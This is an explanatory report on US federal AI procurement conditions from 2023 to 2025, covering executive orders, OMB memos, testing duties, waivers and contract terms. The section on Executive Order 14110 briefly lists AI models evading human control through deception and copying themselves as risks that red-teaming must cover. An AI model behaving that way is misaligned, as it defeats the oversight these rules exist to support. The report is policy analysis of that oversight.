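# How safety conditions in US federal AI procurement changed, 2023 to 2025

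## How the US government sets conditions on the AI it buys

The United States federal government buys artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies and can refuse products that do not meet its terms. A purchase condition is anything a vendor or its product must satisfy to win, keep or be paid under a federal contract. Federal law puts few direct duties on AI developers, so contracts are one of the few ways the government can require them to test a model or hand over the results.

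Two administrations rewrote these conditions between 2023 and 2025. President Joe Biden's administration asked for risk assessments, testing records and incident reports. From January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration kept some of these and dropped others. It also called for faster buying and added a preference for American products and a requirement that language models be ideologically neutral.

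*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, puts the money that agencies had obligated (legally committed) to AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. The ceiling value of those contracts (the most the government may spend under them) was $91.8 billion, and the Department of Defense held 98.9 percent of it. Such totals depend heavily on what is counted as AI. For example, GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reports $5.6 billion in obligations for those three years alone.

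### From statute to payment

A condition usually starts as a general phrase in a law or presidential order. It reaches a vendor only if officials carry it through several more documents, each controlled by different people.

| Link | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually years |
| Executive order (the president's written instruction to the executive branch) | The president alone | A day |
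| OMB memorandum (an instruction to agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget) | The OMB director | Weeks or months |
| Agency policy | The agency's head and senior officials | Months |
| Contract clause | The agency's contracting officer and the vendor | At signing or renewal; in between, usually only if both agree |
| Payment or termination | The contracting officer | Days or weeks |

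In a 2020 statute, Congress told OMB to identify best practices for catching discriminatory effects and unintended consequences of agency AI. An executive order issued the same month required agencies to test their AI regularly. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) made this duty specific by requiring agencies to test any "high-impact" AI use before deploying it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot see the model's code or data must test it another way, such as by querying the service and observing its answers.

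That is hard to do without the vendor's help, so OMB's companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, makes it a contract requirement. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, requires contracts to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. Vendors must also provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation, using data the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that signs such a contract and then refuses access is in breach. The contracting officer can then withhold payment where the contract allows it, decline to renew, or terminate. Federal contracts normally also let the government terminate for its own convenience, even without a breach.

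Executive orders and OMB memos can change much faster than agency policies and signed contracts. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing OMB to revise the Biden administration's memo on AI use, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB issued the replacement seventy days later, on April 3. Agencies then had until September 30 to publish AI strategies and until December 29 to issue detailed policies, according to the National Law Review. M-25-22 applied only to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, and to renewals and extensions after that date. A contract signed in the summer of 2025 could therefore keep its old terms until its next renewal.

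Ordinary contracts also take many standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. Formally changing the FAR is slow because it requires publishing a proposed rule and taking public comment. An agency can act sooner by issuing a class deviation, which authorizes its buyers to depart from the FAR before any formal rulemaking. For example, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) applied an overhaul of the FAR through *Class Deviation* (2026), a memorandum to its commands, military services and defense agencies.

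### The legal base that outlasted the change of president

Presidents Biden and Trump built their memos on the same executive order and the same two statutes.

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, at the end of his first term, and President Biden left it in force. The order sets nine principles for agencies that design, buy or use AI (Federal Register, 2020). Some are broad, such as respect for the nation's values. Under the more technical ones, agencies should use AI only for the kinds of task its developers trained it for, test it regularly, and keep a way to deactivate applications that behave inconsistently with their intended use. The order also required agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. It excluded the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and it created no right to sue.

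Both statutes appear in the notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress ordered OMB to issue a memo on how agencies acquire and use AI, to release a draft for public comment, and to update the memo at least every two years for ten years. Each agency must then publish a plan for complying, or state that it does not use AI and does not expect to. Congress gave OMB 270 days to issue the first memo, until September 2021, but OMB issued it in March 2024, as M-24-10.

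*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 as essentially a repeat of Congress's earlier instruction, since OMB had still produced nothing. But the 2022 act also addressed purchasing. It requires OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts align with the memo on AI use, protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns and secures the data, and include considerations for securing training data and algorithms against misuse or tampering. This requirement is the legal basis for M-25-22, and it expires on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. OMB will still have to give agencies a memo on AI use after that date, but this duty to align contracts with the memo will end unless Congress renews it.

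Congress required a memo and set the subjects it must cover, but left nearly all the substance to OMB. A new president can therefore rewrite the safeguards without Congress, but cannot leave agencies without a memo. Friedler and Selbst think the continuity has deeper causes than the statutes. In their view, a government whose agencies do very different work needs "intermediate instruments", documents specific enough to act on and general enough to cover both a chatbot for benefit claims and a system that detects invasive bullfrogs. They add that some officials served under more than one administration, and that nobody was eager to repeat the drafting and public comment. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, and so has some stake in its legacy. Still, both memos contain the rule with the most force, that an agency must stop using AI that does not meet the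 required safeguards.

### Why the memos bind agencies and not vendors

OMB addresses its memos to the heads of departments and agencies. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB limits the memo to what agencies themselves do with AI and adds that it gives members of the public no rights and places no duties on them. A company must meet the memo's requirements only if the contracting officer includes them in its contract. A person harmed by an agency's AI has no claim under the memo, though other laws on privacy or discrimination may still help.

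Enforcement therefore happens inside the executive branch. Agencies send OMB their compliance plans and inventories. They also report each waiver, which is a written decision by an agency's chief AI officer to excuse a particular AI use from a required safeguard. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB has a single technical office and that agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, so OMB could not plausibly review them one by one. Instead, OMB leaves the judgment to agencies and writes requirements that a non-specialist can check. According to Friedler and Selbst, the resulting rules are mostly about procedure, such as whether the agency did an assessment, and much less about outcomes, such as whether the system treated people properly.

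In line with the 2022 act, M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI would probably be covered. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative while doing other work, but agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose it.

### The exemption for national security systems

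Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 applies to AI that is a component of a national security system. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, takes in any information system, run by an agency or by a contractor for it, that involves

- intelligence activities,
- cryptologic work related to national security,
- command and control of the armed forces, or
- equipment built into weapons.

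It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, and systems that handle classified information under special procedures at all times. Congress excluded routine business systems, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, from the "critical to missions" category.

The exemption depends on the system, regardless of who owns it. The civilian memos cover a Pentagon office that uses a chatbot to help decide personnel cases, but not an operations staff that uses the same chatbot inside a command-and-control system. The memos' testing duties, waiver reports and contract terms don't apply to the exempt systems. For those, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense largely writes these rules for itself and can rewrite them.

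The intelligence agencies have a broader exemption. M-25-22 does not apply to them, and OMB only encourages them to follow the safeguards in M-25-21. The Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) leaves both national security systems and intelligence uses out of the inventories. The Pentagon accounts for most federal spending on AI contracts, so the public record is weakest where most of the money is spent, although some of that money buys ordinary office software that the memos cover.

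### Ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements

The procurement statutes and the FAR govern ordinary federal contracts but not other transaction agreements. Congress created these agreements for NASA in 1958 and has since let eleven other agencies use them, according to training slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025); only the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security may use them for prototypes. Standard terms on intellectual property and reimbursable costs generally do not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* describes officials as having the flexibility to include, amend or exclude terms that a traditional contract would contain.

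No standard clause applies by default, so a duty to test a model or report a failure exists only if somebody negotiates it. A determined official could also write in stricter testing requirements than any standard clause contains.

Defense officials may use other transaction agreements only for research or prototype projects, and the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* requires a written finding for projects expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) notes that executive orders and Pentagon directives call for much wider use of these agreements than the statutes allow, and that one remedy would be for Congress to loosen the statutes.

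After a successful prototype, the department can scale up through either a further agreement of the same kind for production or a standard contract, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. The FAR applies again under a standard contract, but competition is not always required. *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* (2026), in the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, allows a follow-on contract without competition if the original solicitation and agreement provided for one. The terms of a small prototype deal can therefore shape a much larger purchase. GAO put the Pentagon's prototype obligations, including those unrelated to AI, at over $16 billion in fiscal year 2024, and found that the department does not know how far they led to production awards.

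Other transaction agreements are exempt from procurement rules, while national security systems are exempt from the AI memos. The two are easy to confuse because both are common at the Pentagon. M-25-21 covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire under any kind of agreement, so a high-impact use outside a national security system still needs the memo's safeguards even if the agency obtained the model through an other transaction agreement.

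### Four kinds of condition

People on all sides of the debate over federal AI procurement use "safeguards" or "restrictions" to mean four different things without distinguishing them. A government can tighten one while loosening another.

*Agency-use conditions* govern what the agency does with AI. They require the agency to test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, use trained human operators and stop any non-compliant use. They affect the vendor indirectly, through requests for information.

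*Testing and disclosure conditions* cover the developer's testing and require it to disclose evaluation results, known limitations and incident reports. These conditions have the most reach beyond government because a developer often sells much the same model to everyone. A test run for a federal buyer may also benefit the developer's other customers, whereas an impact assessment at one agency protects only the people that agency deals with.

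*Output conditions* govern the content a model generates. The main example is Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

*Permitted-use conditions* concern which uses the developer may forbid. AI companies publish usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with their models and can bar uses that the law allows. With permitted-use conditions, unlike testing requirements, the government asks the developer to give up a restriction. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over such a condition in 2026.

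## Executive Order 14110 and the first binding rules, October 2023 to March 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2, Biden directed the Department of Commerce to make developers of very large models report on their work, a regulatory duty unrelated to purchasing. In section 10, he directed OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI. This led to M-24-10, the first set of safeguards that agencies had to apply to the AI they used, including AI they bought.

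### Reporting by developers of very large models

For section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

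Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the reporting duty depended on how much computation was used to train a model. A developer can estimate that before training, when it may not yet know what the model can do. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical maximum speed reached 10²⁰ operations per second within one data center. At that speed, a cluster would carry out 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

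A developer above the training threshold had to tell the government about

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers,
- who owned and held the model's weights (the file of learned parameters, which is enough to run or copy the model), and how the company protected them, and
- how the model performed in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it behave harmfully), and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

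The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance for the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, tools for influencing real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not set a passing standard or give Commerce the power to block a model's release.

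A company owed these reports because of what it was building, whether or not it sold anything to the government. By contrast, a company can avoid a purchase condition by declining the sale. Section 4.2 also gave an agency buying a chatbot no right to see the vendor's test results.

### Section 10 and the drafting of M-24-10

Section 10 of Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agency use of AI. OMB had to set minimum risk-management practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety, list uses that agencies should presume to have such effects, and require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. The order was weaker on vendors, asking OMB only for recommendations on red-teaming generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), independently checking vendors' claims and documenting purchased systems. It also discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative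 AI and told them to limit access to particular services where a risk assessment justified it.

OMB published a draft memo two days after Biden signed the order, so its staff must have started work earlier. Friedler and Selbst trace much of the memo's text to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House white paper of October 2022 that had no legal force. The memo and the *Blueprint* define the affected rights in similar terms, and some of their sentences on testing are almost the same. Friedler helped write the *Blueprint*, but readers can check the claim by comparing the two texts. OMB named the harms itself and told agencies to manage them. Friedler and Selbst contrast this approach with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept.

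After receiving 208 written comments, OMB issued the final memo on March 28, 2024, the last day of its 150-day deadline. The order had asked only for recommendations on applying the minimum practices to purchased AI. In M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB made the practices mandatory for AI that agencies "developed, used, or procured".

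### Which uses needed safeguards

M-24-10 applied to particular uses of AI, regardless of the model's size. OMB wrote that no system was too simple to count, although the memo's definition of AI excluded software that only follows rules written by people. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate patients' health risks. Such a model is far below the 10²⁶ threshold, but an agency that bases decisions about patients on it may have to apply every safeguard in the memo. By contrast, an agency could use one of the largest models in the world to summarize news articles and have to apply almost none.

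An agency had to check each current or planned use against two definitions. OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy,
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment, or
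- access to critical government resources or services.

AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. A single use could fall under both definitions.

The "principal basis" test excluded AI that played only a minor part in a decision. If a program turns scanned forms into text and an official then reads the file and decides the claim, the program's output is hardly a principal basis for the decision. A score that an official nearly always follows probably is one, even if the official signs the decision. The test is unclear for cases between these, and OMB did not include the phrase in its list of definitions. OMB wrote "a" principal basis, so a decision could have more than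 one.

OMB reduced the uncertainty with an appendix listing uses presumed to affect safety or rights, with fourteen groups for each. The safety list included controlling dams and electrical grids, moving vehicles autonomously, and maintaining election integrity. The rights list included facial recognition by police, risk assessments in immigration cases, screening job applicants and tenants, and detecting fraud in government services. Medical diagnosis was on both lists. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is easier to meet than the principal-basis test. An agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption by finding, in a documented risk assessment of that particular system and its context, that the use did not meet the definition. The officer could not delegate this decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

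### The minimum practices

Agencies had to complete three steps before using either kind of AI.

The first was an impact assessment, in which the agency had to record the AI's purpose and expected benefit, with measurable indicators where possible. The agency also had to record who would be most affected, how the system might fail, and whether its data was good enough for the task. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use the AI.

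The agency then had to test the AI under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. A vendor's benchmark scores would not be enough, because a system that works well on one population or with expert users may fail with others. The agency had to use the results to show that the AI would deliver the expected benefit and that its risks had been sufficiently reduced.

An independent reviewer then had to examine at least the impact assessment and the test results, and could not have been directly involved in developing the system. But the reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, an internal board or a testing office, so an agency could meet the requirement without outside scrutiny.

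While the AI was in use, OMB required agencies to

- monitor it for declining performance, for changes in its effect on rights and safety, and for attacks specific to AI;
- have people review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification, and repeat the real-world testing each time;
- reduce new risks as they appeared, and stop using the AI if the risk stayed above an acceptable level;
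- train and assess its operators, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence;
- identify decisions that the AI could not make without additional human oversight, and build in a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough; and
- describe the system in plain language in the agency's public inventory, and tell people who dealt with a service that it relied on AI if the AI was likely to affect them.

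Agencies had to follow further practices for rights-impacting AI. Before using it, an agency had to test whether the model was less accurate for some demographic groups, and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. It also had to consult affected communities and take their views into account. Once the AI was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring for discrimination and notify people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them. OMB also required agencies, "where practicable", to let people appeal such decisions to a person who could reconsider them and to offer a convenient way to opt out of the AI. That qualifier left agencies a good deal of discretion.

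Intelligence agencies and national security systems were exempt, as they were under the later memos. The Department of Defense had to release totals for its other AI uses, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those uses complied.

### The deadline, extensions and waivers

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to make their new and existing AI systems comply with the rule or stop using them. OMB allowed for an orderly shutdown so that agencies would not have to cut off essential services abruptly.

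An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. It had to apply before October 15, 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and give a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew extensions, so all of them would end by December 2025.

A waiver, by contrast, did not need OMB's approval. The chief AI officer had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that complying with the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer then had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Waivers had no expiry date, but each year the agency had to certify that they were still valid and publish a summary of each one with its justification, unless law or government-wide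 policy prevented publication. The opt-out duty was easier to waive than the others, because it was enough to show that opting out would cause the agency undue hardship or that the human alternative would be less fair than the AI.

### Purchasing: recommendations only

The procurement section of M-24-10 consists of recommendations, so a contracting officer who followed none of them would not have violated it. OMB advised agencies to obtain documentation of a product's capabilities and known limitations, find out where the training data came from, and test vendors' claims in the setting where they would use the product. It suggested terms to stop vendors from using government data without permission to improve their commercial products. For generative AI, it encouraged agencies to write risk-management requirements into their contracts, including adequate testing and the results of red-teaming.

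OMB confirmed this in its published reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). To commenters who had asked for model contract clauses, OMB answered that the memo required no specific contract language and that OMB would address procurement separately, as the Advancing American AI Act required. It did so six months later in M-24-18.

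In the meantime, agencies had mandatory duties that they often could not perform without help from vendors who had no matching obligation. OMB suggested that, until the December deadline, agencies ask vendors to voluntarily take steps such as updating their documentation or doing more testing. The rule on stopping use gave agencies some leverage, since a vendor that refused to cooperate risked losing a customer. But this leverage was weaker where the agency depended on the product, and stopping use did not end the contract or the agency's obligation to pay.

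### Worked example: software that flags benefit claims for fraud

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits has bought software that gives each claim a fraud score. The vendor trained the model on past claims from several customers and considers the model and the training data trade secrets. Staff suspend payment on claims with high scores and investigate them.

The software counts as AI because it learned from data. If it only applied fixed rules, such as "flag two claims with the same bank account", M-24-10 would not apply. Fraud detection in government services is on the rights list, so the software is presumed to be rights-impacting. The chief AI officer could try to rebut that presumption if investigators examined every flagged claim afresh before the agency acted against the claimant. But here staff suspend payment because of the score, so the score is a principal basis for the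 decision.

In its impact assessment, the agency might weigh the fraud it expects to stop against the harm to honest claimants who go without income during an investigation. It also has to assess the training data, which the vendor will not release. After making a reasonable effort to get the data, the agency may rely on the vendor's description of it. That description has to be detailed enough for the agency to document where the data came from, how the vendor prepared it, whether it represents the agency's claimants, and how gaps were handled.

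The agency can also test the software without access to the model or its code. It may submit claims and observe the scores, or give the vendor test claims and get the results back. If it already knows which claims are fraudulent, it can count the mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims. It then flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the people whose payments the agency suspends have done nothing wrong. The agency can also compare error rates across demographic groups if it has the data.

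Such tests have limits. An agency usually knows for certain only about the claims it has investigated, which may not be typical. If it gives the vendor the test claims, the vendor could train on them and inflate the next result, and OMB advised agencies to guard against this. It is also harder to tell from outside whether the model uses a postal code as a stand-in for race, though the agency can change the postal code on a test claim and see whether the score changes.

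If the agency goes ahead, an official who did not work on the system must review the assessment and the test results. The agency then has to train its investigators, monitor the scores and repeat the testing every year. *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the White House cited human oversight of fraud-detecting AI as one example when it announced the policy.

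If the agency stops a claimant's payment because of the software, it must send the claimant a notice with a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal. The agency may delay the notice if sending it would compromise an active law enforcement investigation. It can handle complaints through its ordinary appeals process instead of creating one for AI. It does not have to consult the people it is investigating about the software, though it should consider consulting representative groups or outside experts. Claimants cannot opt out, because OMB exempted AI that agencies use solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

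If the vendor refuses even to describe its training data, the agency cannot complete the impact assessment and must stop using the software unless it has an extension or a waiver. A vendor's secrecy alone does not justify a waiver. The chief AI officer would have to find that insisting on the information would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, perhaps because the agency has no other way of screening its claims. With a waiver, the agency could keep using software it had never fully assessed.

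### Too burdensome, or too easy to waive?

Stanford RegLab (2023) made the most detailed case that the draft was too burdensome. Its letter came from people with long experience in government technology, including the RegLab's director, Daniel Ho, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. They supported the memo's aims, particularly its requirement for real-world testing. But they were concerned that the draft covered any AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision about government benefits or services, which could include campsite permits and the price of mailing a package. They warned that, read literally, the draft could require the Postal Service to let people opt out of the machine reading of handwritten digits, which it began adopting in 1965.

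The letter's signatories also pointed out that existing human systems often work badly. By their figures, 97 percent of unemployment claims were paid on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60 percent during it, and 44 percent of human decisions on eligibility for food assistance contained errors. Delaying a useful tool therefore also harms people. The signatories wanted agencies to be free to adopt somewhat biased AI if it was less biased than the process it replaced. They did not think the power to grant exceptions would solve the problem, because officials risk blame if they waive a safeguard and something goes wrong, but are rarely blamed for delaying a project.

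By contrast, Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023) called the procedures "both achievable and necessary." The research institute valued the ban on systems that fail the requirements and the presumption that certain uses affect people's rights.

OMB conceded much to the first camp. It changed "a basis" to "a principal basis", where the Stanford letter had proposed "the principal basis", and limited the item on benefits to "critical" resources and services. It let agencies use their existing appeals processes, added the opt-out exception for fraud and criminal investigations, and moved the deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024. It also accepted part of the argument about human baselines by letting agencies waive the opt-out where the human alternative would be less fair. These changes address the most extreme examples, such as the postal one, but a small agency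 still has a long list of tasks for each covered use.

Other commenters argued on behalf of vendors that nobody could exhaustively document training sets of hundreds of gigabytes and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. OMB replied that a sufficiently detailed description would be enough, but it kept the requirement because flawed training data strongly affects how a system performs. The Stanford group, by contrast, had suggested that vendors might have to make source code, model weights or training data available, because agencies cannot oversee systems they cannot examine.

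Civil rights groups worried more about waivers and exemptions. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, praised the draft's discrimination testing but warned that agencies had "significant leeway" to waive it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked OMB to tighten the standards for waivers, oversee their use, and remove the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. Others proposed putting time limits on waivers or eliminating them.

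In response, OMB added the annual certification and the public summaries. It did not set time limits, and it declined to commit in advance to tying agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB said it had no choice about national security systems, since Biden's order had excluded them from the memo and promised separate rules for them. When one commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI, OMB cited the two AI statutes and its long-standing authority over federal information policy.

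These changes did not satisfy the critics. On the day of the memo's release, the Brennan Center (2024) noted that agencies would have to report their waivers but nobody outside the executive branch would review them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the memo's broad scope but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly weakened it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network that the memo was one of the most robust frameworks for government AI use but had "major loopholes".

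The Stanford group expected chief AI officers to be too afraid of blame to grant exceptions, while the civil rights groups expected them to grant too many. Nobody could tell from the text which group was right, and evidence became available only when agencies began reporting their waivers in December 2024. But the objection about outside review does not depend on the number of waivers, because a chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the AI.

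## Testing and incident reporting as purchase terms, September 2024 to April 2025

M-24-10 required agencies to test the AI they used but gave them no contract terms for getting a vendor's help. OMB supplied those terms six months later in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued by its director, Shalanda Young (2024). The memo told agencies what to demand in their solicitations (invitations to bid) and contracts, including documentation, access for testing and, for some uses, prompt reports of serious incidents. The Trump administration rescinded it on April 3, 2025, eleven days after it began to apply to most AI contracts.

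Young signed M-24-18 on September 24, 2024, and the White House released it on October 3. The announcement described the federal government as the largest single buyer in the US economy, with more than $100 billion in information technology spending in 2023. OMB hoped to use that buying power to influence the AI market. But like the other OMB memos, M-24-18 applied to vendors only through their contracts, and it had the same main exemptions as M-25-22.

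OMB's wording determined what agencies had to do about each contract term. They had to include a term if OMB wrote "must", while "should" was a recommendation. "Must consider" required agencies to think about a term but allowed them to leave it out. OMB also used "encouraged" and "may", and it weakened several of the "musts" by adding "to the greatest extent practicable".

### Terms for all AI contracts

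Some terms applied regardless of what the AI was used for. Contracts *must* specify who owns the data and the intellectual property, and address how the vendor will handle data, including whether it will disclose the use of copyrighted training material. Agencies *should* obtain the documentation and access they need to understand how a model was trained, and *may* consider asking for training logs. They *should* also require vendors to give notice before adding AI features to a product already under contract. OMB listed as a best practice a permanent ban on using agency data to train commercial models.

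For systems that identify people by their faces or fingerprints, agencies *should* ask for evidence of accuracy across different groups. They *should* also have vendors submit facial recognition systems to NIST for evaluation where feasible.

### Terms for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

Section 4(d) of the memo has the most detailed testing terms, and it covers only AI that affects rights or safety. Agencies *must* obtain whatever information they needed to monitor the system and carry out M-24-10's safeguards. They *must consider* whether to require any of eight kinds:

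- performance figures, including for demographic groups
- the source and quality of the training data
- evaluations of the program that uses the AI
- the test data, and how far it overlaps with the training data
- how the system uses and keeps input data, and whether the vendor can see it
- the model's version, capabilities and safeguards
- its intended purpose, likely side effects and known limitations
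- how well the system protects data

If an agency needed an item on this list to comply with law or policy, it had to write the item into the solicitation or contract. The agency with the fraud-detection software, for example, could now require a description of the training data as a condition of sale, where before it could only ask for one. OMB told agencies to demand more for riskier uses and to consider that a vendor that only deploys another company's model may know little about how that company built it.

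Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must choose the data for its independent evaluations. As far as practicable, the vendor should not have access to that data, because it could train on it.

Vendors must provide enough access and time for the agency or an outside tester to test the system in real conditions. An agency may instead rely on the vendor's own tests if the results are detailed enough, where practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce. This option is cheaper, but the testing is much less independent. Contracts must not stop the agency from disclosing how it tested the system and what it found. Where appropriate, they must require the results of tests for discrimination.

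OMB was much less strict about updates, even though a vendor could replace a model after an agency had tested it. OMB said agencies *must* be able to update their risk controls throughout the contract, but only that they *should consider* requiring vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fell short. It used the same weak wording for terms requiring vendors to monitor their systems and correct unwanted behavior. Because commercial models change often, this was probably the largest gap in the testing terms.

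For AI that affects rights, section 4(e) also required contracts to give the agency any access or information it would need from the vendor to notify people of adverse decisions and handle their appeals.

#### The 72-hour term

To the greatest extent practicable, agencies had to require vendors to have a process for identifying serious AI incidents and malfunctions and disclosing them to the agency. The deadline was 72 hours after the vendor "reasonably believes the incident occurred", or "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident", so an agency could agree to a different deadline and still comply.

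OMB left each agency to define a serious incident, so a vendor could face a different definition at each agency it sold to. OMB's examples included harm to people's rights or safety, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of mission-critical equipment, and death. The law firm Covington pointed out that OMB did not require agencies to agree on a definition, and that agencies had never managed to harmonize their older rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

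Because the reporting period began when the vendor believed an incident had occurred, a vendor that monitored its product badly would have less to report. The agency would also often see the harm first, since its staff hear from the people affected. The reporting term was most useful for faults that only the vendor could see, such as a defect discovered at another customer. Reports went to the agency that held the contract. OMB encouraged agencies to work together and to make it easier for outsiders to report incidents, but it did not set up a central register.

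### Terms for general-purpose generative AI contracts

To apply M-24-10's safeguards, an agency must know how it will use a system. An agency that licenses a chatbot for its whole workforce cannot know this in advance, so in section 4(f) OMB asked for information about the model itself.

OMB called these purchases "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". A purchase qualified if the agency was buying a widely applicable model for purposes it could not feasibly define beforehand, and if either the users were in more than one part of the agency or the contract was open to more than one. A chatbot that a vendor added to an existing cloud contract counted if it met both conditions. A tool that only answered questions about passport forms failed the first. For generative AI outside the definition, OMB strongly encouraged agencies to seek the same terms where appropriate.

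| Term in section 4(f) | Wording |
|---|---|
| (i) Vendor makes realistic AI-generated audio, images and video identifiable as such and traceable to the model, for example with watermarks | Must |
| (i) Vendor documents how it trained and evaluated the model, including data, data labor, computing power and architecture | Must |
| (ii) Vendor protects against uses contrary to law and policy, for example with monitoring tools or refusals of prohibited requests | Must consider |
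| (iii) Vendor uses best practices to prevent toxic, false, illegal, violent or otherwise harmful output | Must |
| (iii) Vendor makes best efforts to filter known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery out of the training data | Must |
| (iii) Vendor documents the filters and other components that limit harmful output | Must |
| (iv) Agency compares the performance, cost, safety, security and trustworthiness of available products, and does not favor proprietary ones merely for being proprietary | Must |
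| (iv) Agency compares products on the kinds of task its staff will do most | May |
| (v) Vendor documents tests before deployment and afterwards, red-teaming results (including relevant ones from third parties), and steps taken to fix problems | Must |
| (v) Documentation is detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, where appropriate and practicable, reproduce the results | Should |
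| (v) Agency chooses risk categories for the documentation to cover, beyond those the vendor tested | Should |
| (v) Agency requires coverage of nine listed risk categories | Encouraged |
| (v) Agency accepts test records from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, as part of compliance | May |
| (vi) Agency weighs the environmental impact of training and using the model | Should consider |

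An agency that accepted the institute's records still had to request further documentation where appropriate, so the institute's testing did not serve as certification.

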